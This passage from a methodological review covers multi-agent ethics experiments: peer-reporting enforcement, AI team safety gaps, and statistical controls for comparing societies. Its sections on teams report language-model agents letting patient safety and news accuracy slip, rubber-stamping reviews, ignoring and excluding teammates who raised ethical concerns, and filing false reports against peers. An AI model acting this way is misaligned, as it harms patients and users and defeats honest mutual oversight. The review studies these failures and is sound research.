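Having a small language model check each report before anyone is removed usually helps, but agents still face no penalty for false reports. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This deters false reports, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose correct report the small model wrongly rejects. Unlike Axelrod's metanorm, this rule makes not reporting the safest choice. In an evolutionary model from *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), penalizing agents who punished others reduced cooperation below its level without any institution.

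Their better mechanism gives each agent a reliability score ρ, which depends on its whole record:

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+c}$$

Here v is the number of its reports that passed the check, and c is a penalty for those that failed. In the simple version, c is the number of failures, f. In the escalating version, the first failure adds 3 to c, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, so c = 3f(f + 1)/2.

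Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to the target's running total, and the small model checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report alone is enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target. The next table, calculated from the formula, shows how quickly each version discounts an unreliable reporter.

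| Failed reports | Score with no valid reports, simple | Score with no valid reports, escalating | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3, simple | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 10 | 90 |

Under the simple version, an agent can keep its influence while indefinitely filing one false report for every two valid ones, but escalation prevents this.

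### Fewer wrongful removals

In the main comparison, the best mechanism removed innocent agents at half the simple rule's rate, with the same rate of correct removals. The table gives a broader measure for the fine-tuned agents, comparing correct with wrongful removals over the whole run. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
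| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove authors of failed reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score, simple | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

There were 12 combinations of world and agent type, including the populations made non-compliant by prompts. The escalating score came first in four of them and second in seven. Where prompts encouraged agents to misuse reporting, removing agents whose reports failed worked best in five of six cases. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect would still do better with the escalating score, because its worst results are much less bad.

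Small differences in the table mean little. The escalating score in the marketing world is 2.76 in the table, which uses eight seeds, but it reached 3.40 in a separate test with four seeds and otherwise identical settings.

Fifteen rounds may also be too few to expose a weakness of escalation. Each failure is penalized more heavily than the last, so the score of any agent that keeps making occasional mistakes eventually falls toward zero. An honest agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports would have a score of 0.64 after 120 reports, already below a newcomer's. Axelrod's metanorm also looked stable until other researchers ran it for longer. A permanent platform would probably have to let old mistakes expire.

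Ye and Steinhardt measure how accurately each rule removes agents, which differs from how well the society does. In the marketing world, the agents share at most 64 votes per round however honest they are, so enforcement mostly changes who gets the votes. Enforcement would mainly benefit users, who would see fewer deceptive advertisements, but the experiment doesn't measure their welfare.

### Teams without a norm-breaker

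A norm can also fail when every agent is cooperative. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divides the work among eight coders who cannot message each other. They tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs of each model in each arrangement.

In one task, the agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They have a safety goal of catching 95% of cases and a business goal of spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 have sepsis. The agents therefore cannot fully meet both goals. In the other task, they build a program that recommends news articles. The most-viewed articles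 are mostly misinformation.

The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored than single agents.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a single task, would not have predicted this.

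A program can score 100% on safety by treating every patient, but only at four times the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aim for the single agent's compromise between safety and budget rather than the highest possible safety score. They also tested a single agent whose prompt stressed its responsibility for safety. Like the matched fine-tuning, this is a useful control, because without it a change to the team might seem effective when the improvement came only from mentioning safety.

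### Whose job is safety?

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than the single agent, even though any of their nine agents could have done so. Differences in these behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task. Neither figure proves causation, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them.

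They then tried several changes to the team. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the unchanged team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a published safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
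| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the whole program and has authority to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, teams with a safety lead matched the single agent on average, though the lead helped Opus 4.1 little and closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.7. In the news task, a safety lead alone barely helped. The specification, which the manager writes before dividing the work, seems to work differently. It probably made each coder more cautious but did not lead agents to test more. Using both was the most reliable remedy, and it also worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

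The group chat did not help reliably, which is easy to miss from its average effect. In the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder in the sepsis task that safety was their personal responsibility. Making one agent responsible worked better than making all eight responsible, which fits the explanation that agents who share responsibility leave the problem to each other.

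An earlier study of the same tasks, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), suggests why review fails. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In consulting teams, agents sometimes ignored teammates who raised ethical concerns, then dropped them from their emails.

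It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond Claude. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between teams and single agents for two GPT models, though one scored low on ethics even alone and the other struggled to work in a team at all. They also found that the sepsis gap fell from about 15 points with Opus 4.1 to less than 1 with Opus 4.5, while the news gap stayed the same. Srinivasan and colleagues later measured large sepsis gaps in newer Claude models, so this improvement either didn't last or didn't carry over to their teams. It is unclear how much of the change comes from the models, because the two studies organized their teams differently.

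## What the experiments share, and which controls they need

Most of these experiments compare a society that has an ethical component with one that doesn't, measuring totals, inequality and survival. The experiments differ in what else changes between the two societies and in how often researchers repeat the comparison.

The tables below compare ten of the experiments. The last, *Elessar* (2020) by Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, simulated the users of a phone app whose agents decide how widely to share each user's location. The tables leave out Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, whose results are mainly learning curves.

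| Experiment | What differed | What stayed equal | Population | Independent runs | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder-keeper norm | When agents may attack an eater | World, starting strength | Uniform; half and half | 100 | Density of agents |
| Metanorms | Punishment of bystanders | Other payoffs, selection rule | Evolving | 5, later 1,000 | Run length, mutation, payoffs, selection rule |
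| Taboo berries | Which berries mark an agent | Berries, poison, learner | Uniform | 15 | Group size, colours, delay of the poison |
| Moral learners | Moral reward | Game, learner | Pairs; mixed groups | 100 per pair, 20 per group | Game, majority type |
| Ethical gathering game | Ethical reward | Individual rewards | Uniform | No repeats mentioned | Size of the donation box |
| RAWL·E | Sanction and several other rewards | Learner, observations | Uniform | Not stated | World settings, without a breakdown |
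| PriENE | Principle behind the sanction | World, learner | Uniform | Not stated | None reported |
| GovSim | Statement about everyone's catch | Language model, world | Uniform | 5 per model and scenario | Model, scenario |
| Peer reporting | Enforcement rule | Agents, worlds | Half and half | 8 | Number of agents, model, training data |
| Elessar | How agents choose | Users' preferences | Uniform | 3 | Mix of users' attitudes |

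The next table shows how the ethical society compared with its baseline. A dash means the outcome doesn't apply or no comparison has been published.

| Experiment | Welfare | Inequality | Survival | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder-keeper norm | 18% higher than strategic agents | Lower | – | – |
| Metanorms | Higher while the norm holds | – | Norm collapses in most long runs | – |
| Taboo berries | Higher in mid-training with a second taboo | – | – | Faster |
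| Moral learners | Higher in the prisoner's dilemma with one ethical player | Higher in that case | – | Slow with the equality reward |
| Ethical gathering game | Equal to 37% lower | Lower | Both survive in 100% of games, up from 40% | – |
| RAWL·E | Well-being 5% and 16% higher | Lower | Slightly longer | No loss visible at the end |
| PriENE | 14% higher | Lower | 12% longer | – |
| GovSim | 29 units more per agent | Mixed | 4 months longer | – |
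| Peer reporting | – | – | – | – |
| Elessar | 2% higher than majority voting | Lower | – | – |

Inequality fell in most of the experiments that measured it. The effect on welfare was less consistent. The learning column is nearly empty, and the peer-reporting row has no outcomes because *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* measures the accuracy of removals, not welfare.

The number of runs also tends to fall as agents need more computation to train. Rule-based agents played hundreds of matches, while the deep Q-networks in RAWL·E and PriENE may have had one training run per society. Some of the most ambitious claims about learning agents therefore have the weakest statistical support.

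### Separating the ethics from the rest of the reward

An ethical reward changes which acts an agent is rewarded for, but it can also change the size of the rewards and how often the agent gets feedback. To attribute a difference in results to the ethics, an experimenter needs baselines that match the ethical society in reward size and feedback frequency.

The first such baseline has the same reward scale as the ethically constrained society. RAWL·E lacked one, because its agents earned less for eating than the baseline agents and also received a sanction, in this case a bonus for helping. A two-by-two design would separate the two changes. Suppose that the minimum well-being is 6 in the baseline society, 7 with only the altered rewards, 7 with only the sanction and 11 with both. The sanction then adds 1 under the baseline rewards and 4 under the altered ones, so most of the gain comes from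 the combination. An experimenter who compared only the baseline society with the one that had both changes would see a gain of 5 and might credit all of it to the sanction.

Shrinking every reward by the same proportion can change how a neural network learns, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. The RAWL·E learner uses the Huber loss, a formula that limits how strongly a large prediction error can alter the network. Smaller rewards produce smaller errors, so fewer errors reach the limit.

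A second baseline would give agents the same bonus for an ethically neutral act, such as entering a marked cell. If this society also did better, the extra goal may have helped simply by making agents explore more. This is plausible because a curiosity reward did about as well as a social one in the Cleanup study *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. The neutral act should be about as hard to learn as the ethical one, and agents should earn the bonus about as often.

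Another version gives each baseline agent the bonuses that one RAWL·E agent earned in a separate simulation. The bonuses then match in size and frequency but don't depend on what the recipient does. Psychologists who study animal learning call this a yoked control. It shows whether the bonus has an effect apart from the behaviour it is meant to teach.

Singh and colleagues ran a good control of this kind in the survival game Craftax, though with single agents instead of a society. Their per-episode budget agent learned from a different objective than the weighted agent and could also observe its score and penalties so far. They therefore trained a third agent with the weighted objective and the extra observation.

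This control agent averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted agent with a similar score. The budget agent averaged 1.04, even though it scored higher than both. The extra information alone therefore did not produce the budget agent's result. The evidence is limited, with three training runs per method, but the design is right for separating the effect of the extra information from that of the budget method.

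### Tuning both societies

A learner's settings, such as how far each new experience shifts its estimates, can affect its results as much as its reward does. If researchers tune these settings for the ethical agents but not for the baseline, the comparison is biased in favour of the ethical society.

Searching for the best settings also exaggerates results. If ten settings are equally good and an experimenter tries each once, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean by luck alone. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the settings for each method, then comparing the methods in new runs. Both methods should get the same search effort.

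They also advise checking whether the best value lies at the edge of the range tried. In RAWL·E, Woodgate and colleagues chose three settings at the edge: the lowest learning rate, the largest number of units per layer and the shortest interval between updates of the target network. Values beyond those edges might have suited either society better. Woodgate and colleagues don't say whether they chose the settings based on the performance of the RAWL·E agents, the baseline agents or both.

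Singh and colleagues used identical settings for all methods, which is simpler but can be unfair if the shared values happen to suit one method. Their experiment did include a useful check. In theory, no method should beat the best weighted sums on average score and average violations together, because some weighting can match any point on the curve of best trade-offs between the two. The new method did not beat them, and they argue that if it had, the likely explanation would have been a badly tuned baseline.

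Comparisons of societies could include a check like this too. For example, a maximin sanction should bring little benefit when all agents have equal access to food, because there is no inequality to correct. If the ethical society still did much better under those conditions, the researchers would have reason to suspect the tuning or the reward scale.

### Measures that the rule does not target

Survival and food eaten were a harder test of RAWL·E than well-being, because the sanction did not target them directly. Elessar shows that measures that aren't directly targeted can be difficult to find.

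An Elessar agent chooses among a few ways of sharing its user's location, such as with everyone, with friends, with companions or with nobody. Each option serves people's pleasure, privacy, recognition and security to different degrees. For option a, the agent calculates S, the weighted sum of everyone's shortfalls from the best available result on each value, and R, the largest single shortfall. It then prefers the option with the lowest

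$$Q_a=k\,\frac{S_a-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}+(1-k)\,\frac{R_a-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Raising k gives more weight to the group's total and less to the person with the most to lose. In an example from Ajmeri and colleagues, Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who cares a great deal about privacy. Frank's mother wants to know where Frank is.

| Option | S | R | Q with k = 0.5 |
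|---|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Share with common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Share only with Frank's mother | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the smallest total shortfall, but 4 of its 4.5 points fall on Harold's privacy, which matters most to him. The agent accepts a slightly larger total and tells only the mother.

Ajmeri and colleagues compared this method with three baselines. One considers only the phone's owner, one always picks the most restrictive option that anyone prefers, and one picks the most common preference. In the table, fairness is the reciprocal of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period, so higher is better.

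| Method | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Phone's user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Having three baselines is a strength, because beating only the selfish method would show much less than beating majority voting as well. But the experience scores come from the same kind of preference ratings that the Elessar agents use to choose, so an agent built to limit the total and the largest shortfall should do well on the average and minimum scores. Asking people how satisfied they were with the agents' choices would give an independent measure. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that real-life experience may differ from survey answers.

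### Every mix from 0 to 100%

Eight of the ten experiments tell us something about uniform societies or a single mix, but few show what happens in between. Let x be the share of ethical agents, E(x) their average result and B(x) that of the baseline agents. The society's average is

$$W(x)=x\,E(x)+(1-x)\,B(x)$$

In the finder-keeper model without memory, W is 4,727 with no norm-followers and 5,585 when everyone follows the norm. A straight line between them predicts 5,156 for an even mix, but the actual figure was 4,266, lower than in either uniform society. The result for the even mix therefore could not have been predicted from the two uniform societies.

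Varying the share of ethical agents in steps of 10% would show roughly where the average starts to rise and whether ethical agents ever overtake baseline agents. The experiments should also include a single ethical agent among baseline agents, to test whether the norm could start to spread by imitation, and a single baseline agent among ethical ones, to test whether an agent gains by breaking the norm.

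Researchers can mix constrained and baseline learning agents in two ways. They can train a new society at each proportion, so that the agents adapt to that mix. Or they can train each type in a separate society and then combine the agents without further training, which is closer to what happens when different companies release their agents into the same market. The two methods could give very different results, because an agent trained only among helpful agents has had no reason to learn caution.

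Ajmeri and colleagues did not mix their methods within one society, but they call exploitation by unethical agents an obvious challenge and partly an unavoidable consequence of ethics. They suggest sanctions and guilt as possible safeguards.

### Why significance is easy to get in a simulation

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In a simulation, the experimenter can usually add more episodes easily, and with enough of them almost any real difference becomes significant, however small.

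With n observations per society and a pooled standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between the means is s√(2/n). Dividing the difference by this gives the usual test statistic, t. Since Cohen's d is the difference divided by s,

$$t\approx d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

A result is significant at p < 0.01 if t is at least about 2.6. RAWL·E's effect on survival in the allotment world is 0.11, which is negligible by the paper's own standard. With 2,000 episodes per society, this effect gives a t of about 3.5 and is significant. With 50 episodes per society, the same effect would give a t of 0.55, well below the threshold.

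The formula can also help us work out what Woodgate and colleagues counted as an observation. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks rather than means, but t is a reasonable guide to its result. The table shows what t would be for several of their effect sizes.

| Measure | Cohen's d | t if n = 50 | t if n = 2,000 | Reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time, allotment | 0.11 | 0.55 | 3.5 | Yes |
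| Total berries, allotment | 0.14 | 0.70 | 4.4 | No |
| Fewest berries, allotment | 0.27 | 1.4 | 8.5 | No |
| Total well-being, capabilities | 0.45 | 2.3 | 14.2 | No |
| Total well-being, allotment | 0.64 | 3.2 | 20.2 | Yes |

All five results would be significant if every test had used 2,000 episodes, but the survival result would not be if every test had used 50 observations. The published results fit if the survival test used episodes and the other four used the 50 time steps of an episode, averaged over all episodes. This is an inference from the published numbers, and checking the experiment's public code should confirm or refute it.

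Woodgate and colleagues say they chose the Mann–Whitney test because the sample size k is small. Elsewhere in the paper, k is the number of agents, which is four, but that can't be the sample size in these tests. With four observations in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, even if every RAWL·E value exceeds every baseline value.

Time steps are a poor sample. The number of berries eaten by step 30 is nearly the same as the number eaten by step 29, so 50 steps contain far less information than 50 separate episodes.

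RAWL·E has 14 outcomes across its two worlds. Testing 14 independent outcomes at p < 0.01 gives about a 13% chance of at least one false positive when the societies don't differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for instance by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

A small or noisy experiment will often find no significant difference in task performance between ethical and baseline agents, even if the ethical agents do much worse. To show that ethical agents perform as well as baseline agents, a study therefore needs data that exclude a loss large enough to matter.

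A non-inferiority test can be used to check whether an ethically constrained society performs worse than the baseline by more than a tolerable amount. The experimenter chooses the largest tolerable loss, Δ, in advance and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the ethical society's gain over the baseline. The ethical society counts as non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −Δ.

In RAWL·E's allotment world, the average number of berries eaten was 18.94 in the baseline society and 20.60 in the ethical one, with standard deviations of 11.35 and 12.28. The gain is 1.66 berries, and its interval is

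$$1.66\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{11.35^2+12.28^2}{n}}$$

Suppose we tolerate a loss of 10%, or 1.9 berries.

| Observations per society | 95% interval for the gain | Excludes a loss of 1.9 berries? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3.0 to 6.3 | No |
| 2,000 | 0.9 to 2.4 | Yes |

With 50 observations, the ethical society could be eating 3 fewer berries, a loss of 16%, whereas with 2,000 the interval for the difference would include only gains. The interval based on 2,000 observations is valid only if the standard deviations measure how episodes differ from each other. They seem to measure how the average changes over 50 steps, so the published figures don't establish whether the ethical society eats more or less.

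With these standard deviations, an experimenter would need about 610 independent observations of each society to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% loss if the two societies really ate the same amount. The choice of 10% is as much a moral judgement as a statistical one, because people might accept a larger loss of berries to prevent starvation than to make a comfortable society slightly more equal.

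Two results can be statistically the same because the data are too uncertain to show a difference. Singh and colleagues report that, compared with an agent without ethical training, their budget agent lost 2.9 ± 1.1 points and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.7 ± 1.7, which is statistically the same loss. Those margins leave room for a true difference of up to about 2 points, or 6% of the score. A difference of that size may well be acceptable, but this result is weaker than their statement that the per-episode guarantee doesn't reduce the score.

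### Episodes are not training runs

Test episodes from one trained society cannot replace repeated training runs, because every episode uses the same finished networks.

Let σ_r be the standard deviation between training runs and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes within a run. With R runs and m test episodes for each, the standard error of a society's mean is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Rm}}$$

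Suppose σ_r is 2 berries and σ_e is 12. One run with 2,000 episodes has a standard error of 2.02 berries, and more episodes cannot bring it below 2. Ten runs with 200 episodes each use the same number of test episodes but have a standard error of 0.69. The 2,000 episodes from one run give about the same standard error as one episode from each of 36 separately trained societies. The experimenter couldn't discover this from the single run, because one run contains no information about σ_r.

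*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one analysis of a set of Atari games found that comparing average scores from five runs per game gave false positives more than half the time.

How many runs are enough depends on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level, the number needed for each society is roughly

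$$R\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma_r}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to training runs whose scores have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. In the berry example, if there were truly no loss, ruling out a 10% loss would take about 18 trained societies of each kind.

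*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, suggests that fewer runs may be enough. Averaged over its tasks, the margin of error was about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs reduced it little on most tasks. The two accounts are compatible, because five runs may show that one society eats twice as much as another, but a 22% margin is far too wide to rule out a 10% loss.

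When all R runs succeed on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a society survives, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is R/(R + 3.84). *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this interval for its 50 training runs and gets a lower limit of 92.9%. With five successes in five runs, as in Axelrod's metanorms game or GPT-4-turbo's fishery, the limit is only 57%.

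That paper also starts run 1 of every method from the same random state, run 2 from another shared state, and so on, then averages the differences within pairs. Pairing requires no extra runs and helps when a lucky start benefits both methods. It may help less in a society of learning agents, because one different move early on can make two paired runs diverge.

The survey describes a standard way to stop unusual runs from dominating, which is to average only the middle half of the runs. In experiments on ethics, this could hide the worst outcomes completely. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the metanorms game, 13% of runs collapsed, and this average would exclude all of them. Patterson and colleagues urge caution about dropping outliers in general. Studies of societies should report the share of runs that end in collapse alongside the average.

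In language-model societies, too, repeating a GovSim run shows how one model's agents vary, but not how another model or a retrained copy would behave. The matched fine-tuning in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* is a strong control, but its eight seeds appear to be repeats of the simulation rather than of the fine-tuning. Tennant and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with five seeds.

Elessar is limited more by its survey sample than by the length of its runs. Its agents don't learn, and each moves to a random new place after every step, so three runs of 2,000 steps give fairly precise averages. But the 580 agents take their preferences from only 58 students, with ten agents per student. If those students differ from the app's real users, longer runs would not correct for that.

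### One setting at a time, or all together

A result can be free of all these problems and still depend on the settings of one simulated world. Galán and Izquierdo recommend finding the range of settings over which a conclusion holds. They changed Axelrod's settings one at a time and found that several of these changes reversed his result on their own.

They also distinguish the idea behind a model from the program that expresses it. If several programs express the idea equally well, only conclusions that hold in all of them can be attributed to the idea, so they tried four selection rules. They used simplified mathematics to decide where to look, and this analysis gave the first sign that a stronger temptation might protect the norm.

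One-at-a-time analysis needs few runs and is easy to interpret, but it can miss effects that appear only when settings change together. Suppose the ethical society gains 5 units in the standard world, 5 when food is scarcer and 5 when the grid is larger, but loses 5 when food is scarcer and the grid is larger. An experimenter who changes one setting at a time sees a gain of 5 in every test and concludes that the result is robust.

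In RAWL·E's standard world, for example, a berry extends an agent's life by ten steps. Woodgate and colleagues also tried a setting in which each berry adds 1.0 health and each step removes 0.1.

| Health per berry | Health lost per step | Steps of life per berry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Hardly any agent needs help when a berry sustains it for 100 steps, but if a berry sustains it for only one, an agent that gives berries away may soon need help itself. Changing both settings restores the original ten steps per berry, although starting health runs out ten times as fast. Testing each setting alone could not show how sharing would work with both changed.

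Global sensitivity analysis varies all the settings together. The experimenter draws combinations from across the whole range, runs both societies in each, and records the ethical society's gain, Y. The next step is to measure how much of the variation in Y comes from each setting Xᵢ:

$$S_i=\frac{\text{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

This measures how much the average gain changes with one setting, relative to the total variation. In the example with food and grid size, the four gains are 5, 5, 5 and −5. Each setting alone accounts for a third of the variation, and the remaining third comes from their combination, which one-at-a-time tests cannot detect.

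Woodgate and colleagues list two possible values each for the grid, the number of agents, starting health, health per berry and health lost per step, and three each for the number of berries and the minimum health for throwing. That makes 2⁵ × 3² = 288 combinations for each of the two scenarios. Changing one setting at a time would cover only 10 of them. Woodgate and colleagues claim consistent results but don't say which combinations they base this on.

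Testing all 288 combinations with ten training runs of each society would take 5,760 runs per scenario. A random sample of perhaps 60 combinations, with one or two runs of each society, would take far fewer runs and still show how often the ethical society did better than the baseline and under which conditions it did worse.

The abstract of *Elessar* similarly claims that its results are stable across societies of different sizes and connectedness, but the body of the paper reports only one size, 580 agents, and one type of network. The figures given for that network are also inconsistent, since 580 agents with the stated 3,445 links would have a density of 0.021, not the stated 0.014.

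Ajmeri and colleagues do give full results for something else they varied, the users' attitudes to privacy. They simulated a mixed society and three in which most users were cautious, careful case by case, or casual about sharing. Elessar had the highest fairness and the best worst-case experience in all four. The average experience was less consistent:

| Majority of users | Elessar, average | Majority voting, average | Elessar, worst | Majority voting, worst |
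|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.253 | 1.200 | −0.704 | −1.270 |
| Careful case by case | 1.304 | 1.277 | −0.464 | −0.857 |
| Casual | 1.383 | 1.387 | −0.667 | −0.921 |

Among casual users, majority voting gave an average about 0.3% better. Most people would probably give up that much to improve the worst case. Readers can judge this trade-off because the paper reports results for each society separately, rather than just stating that the results were consistent.
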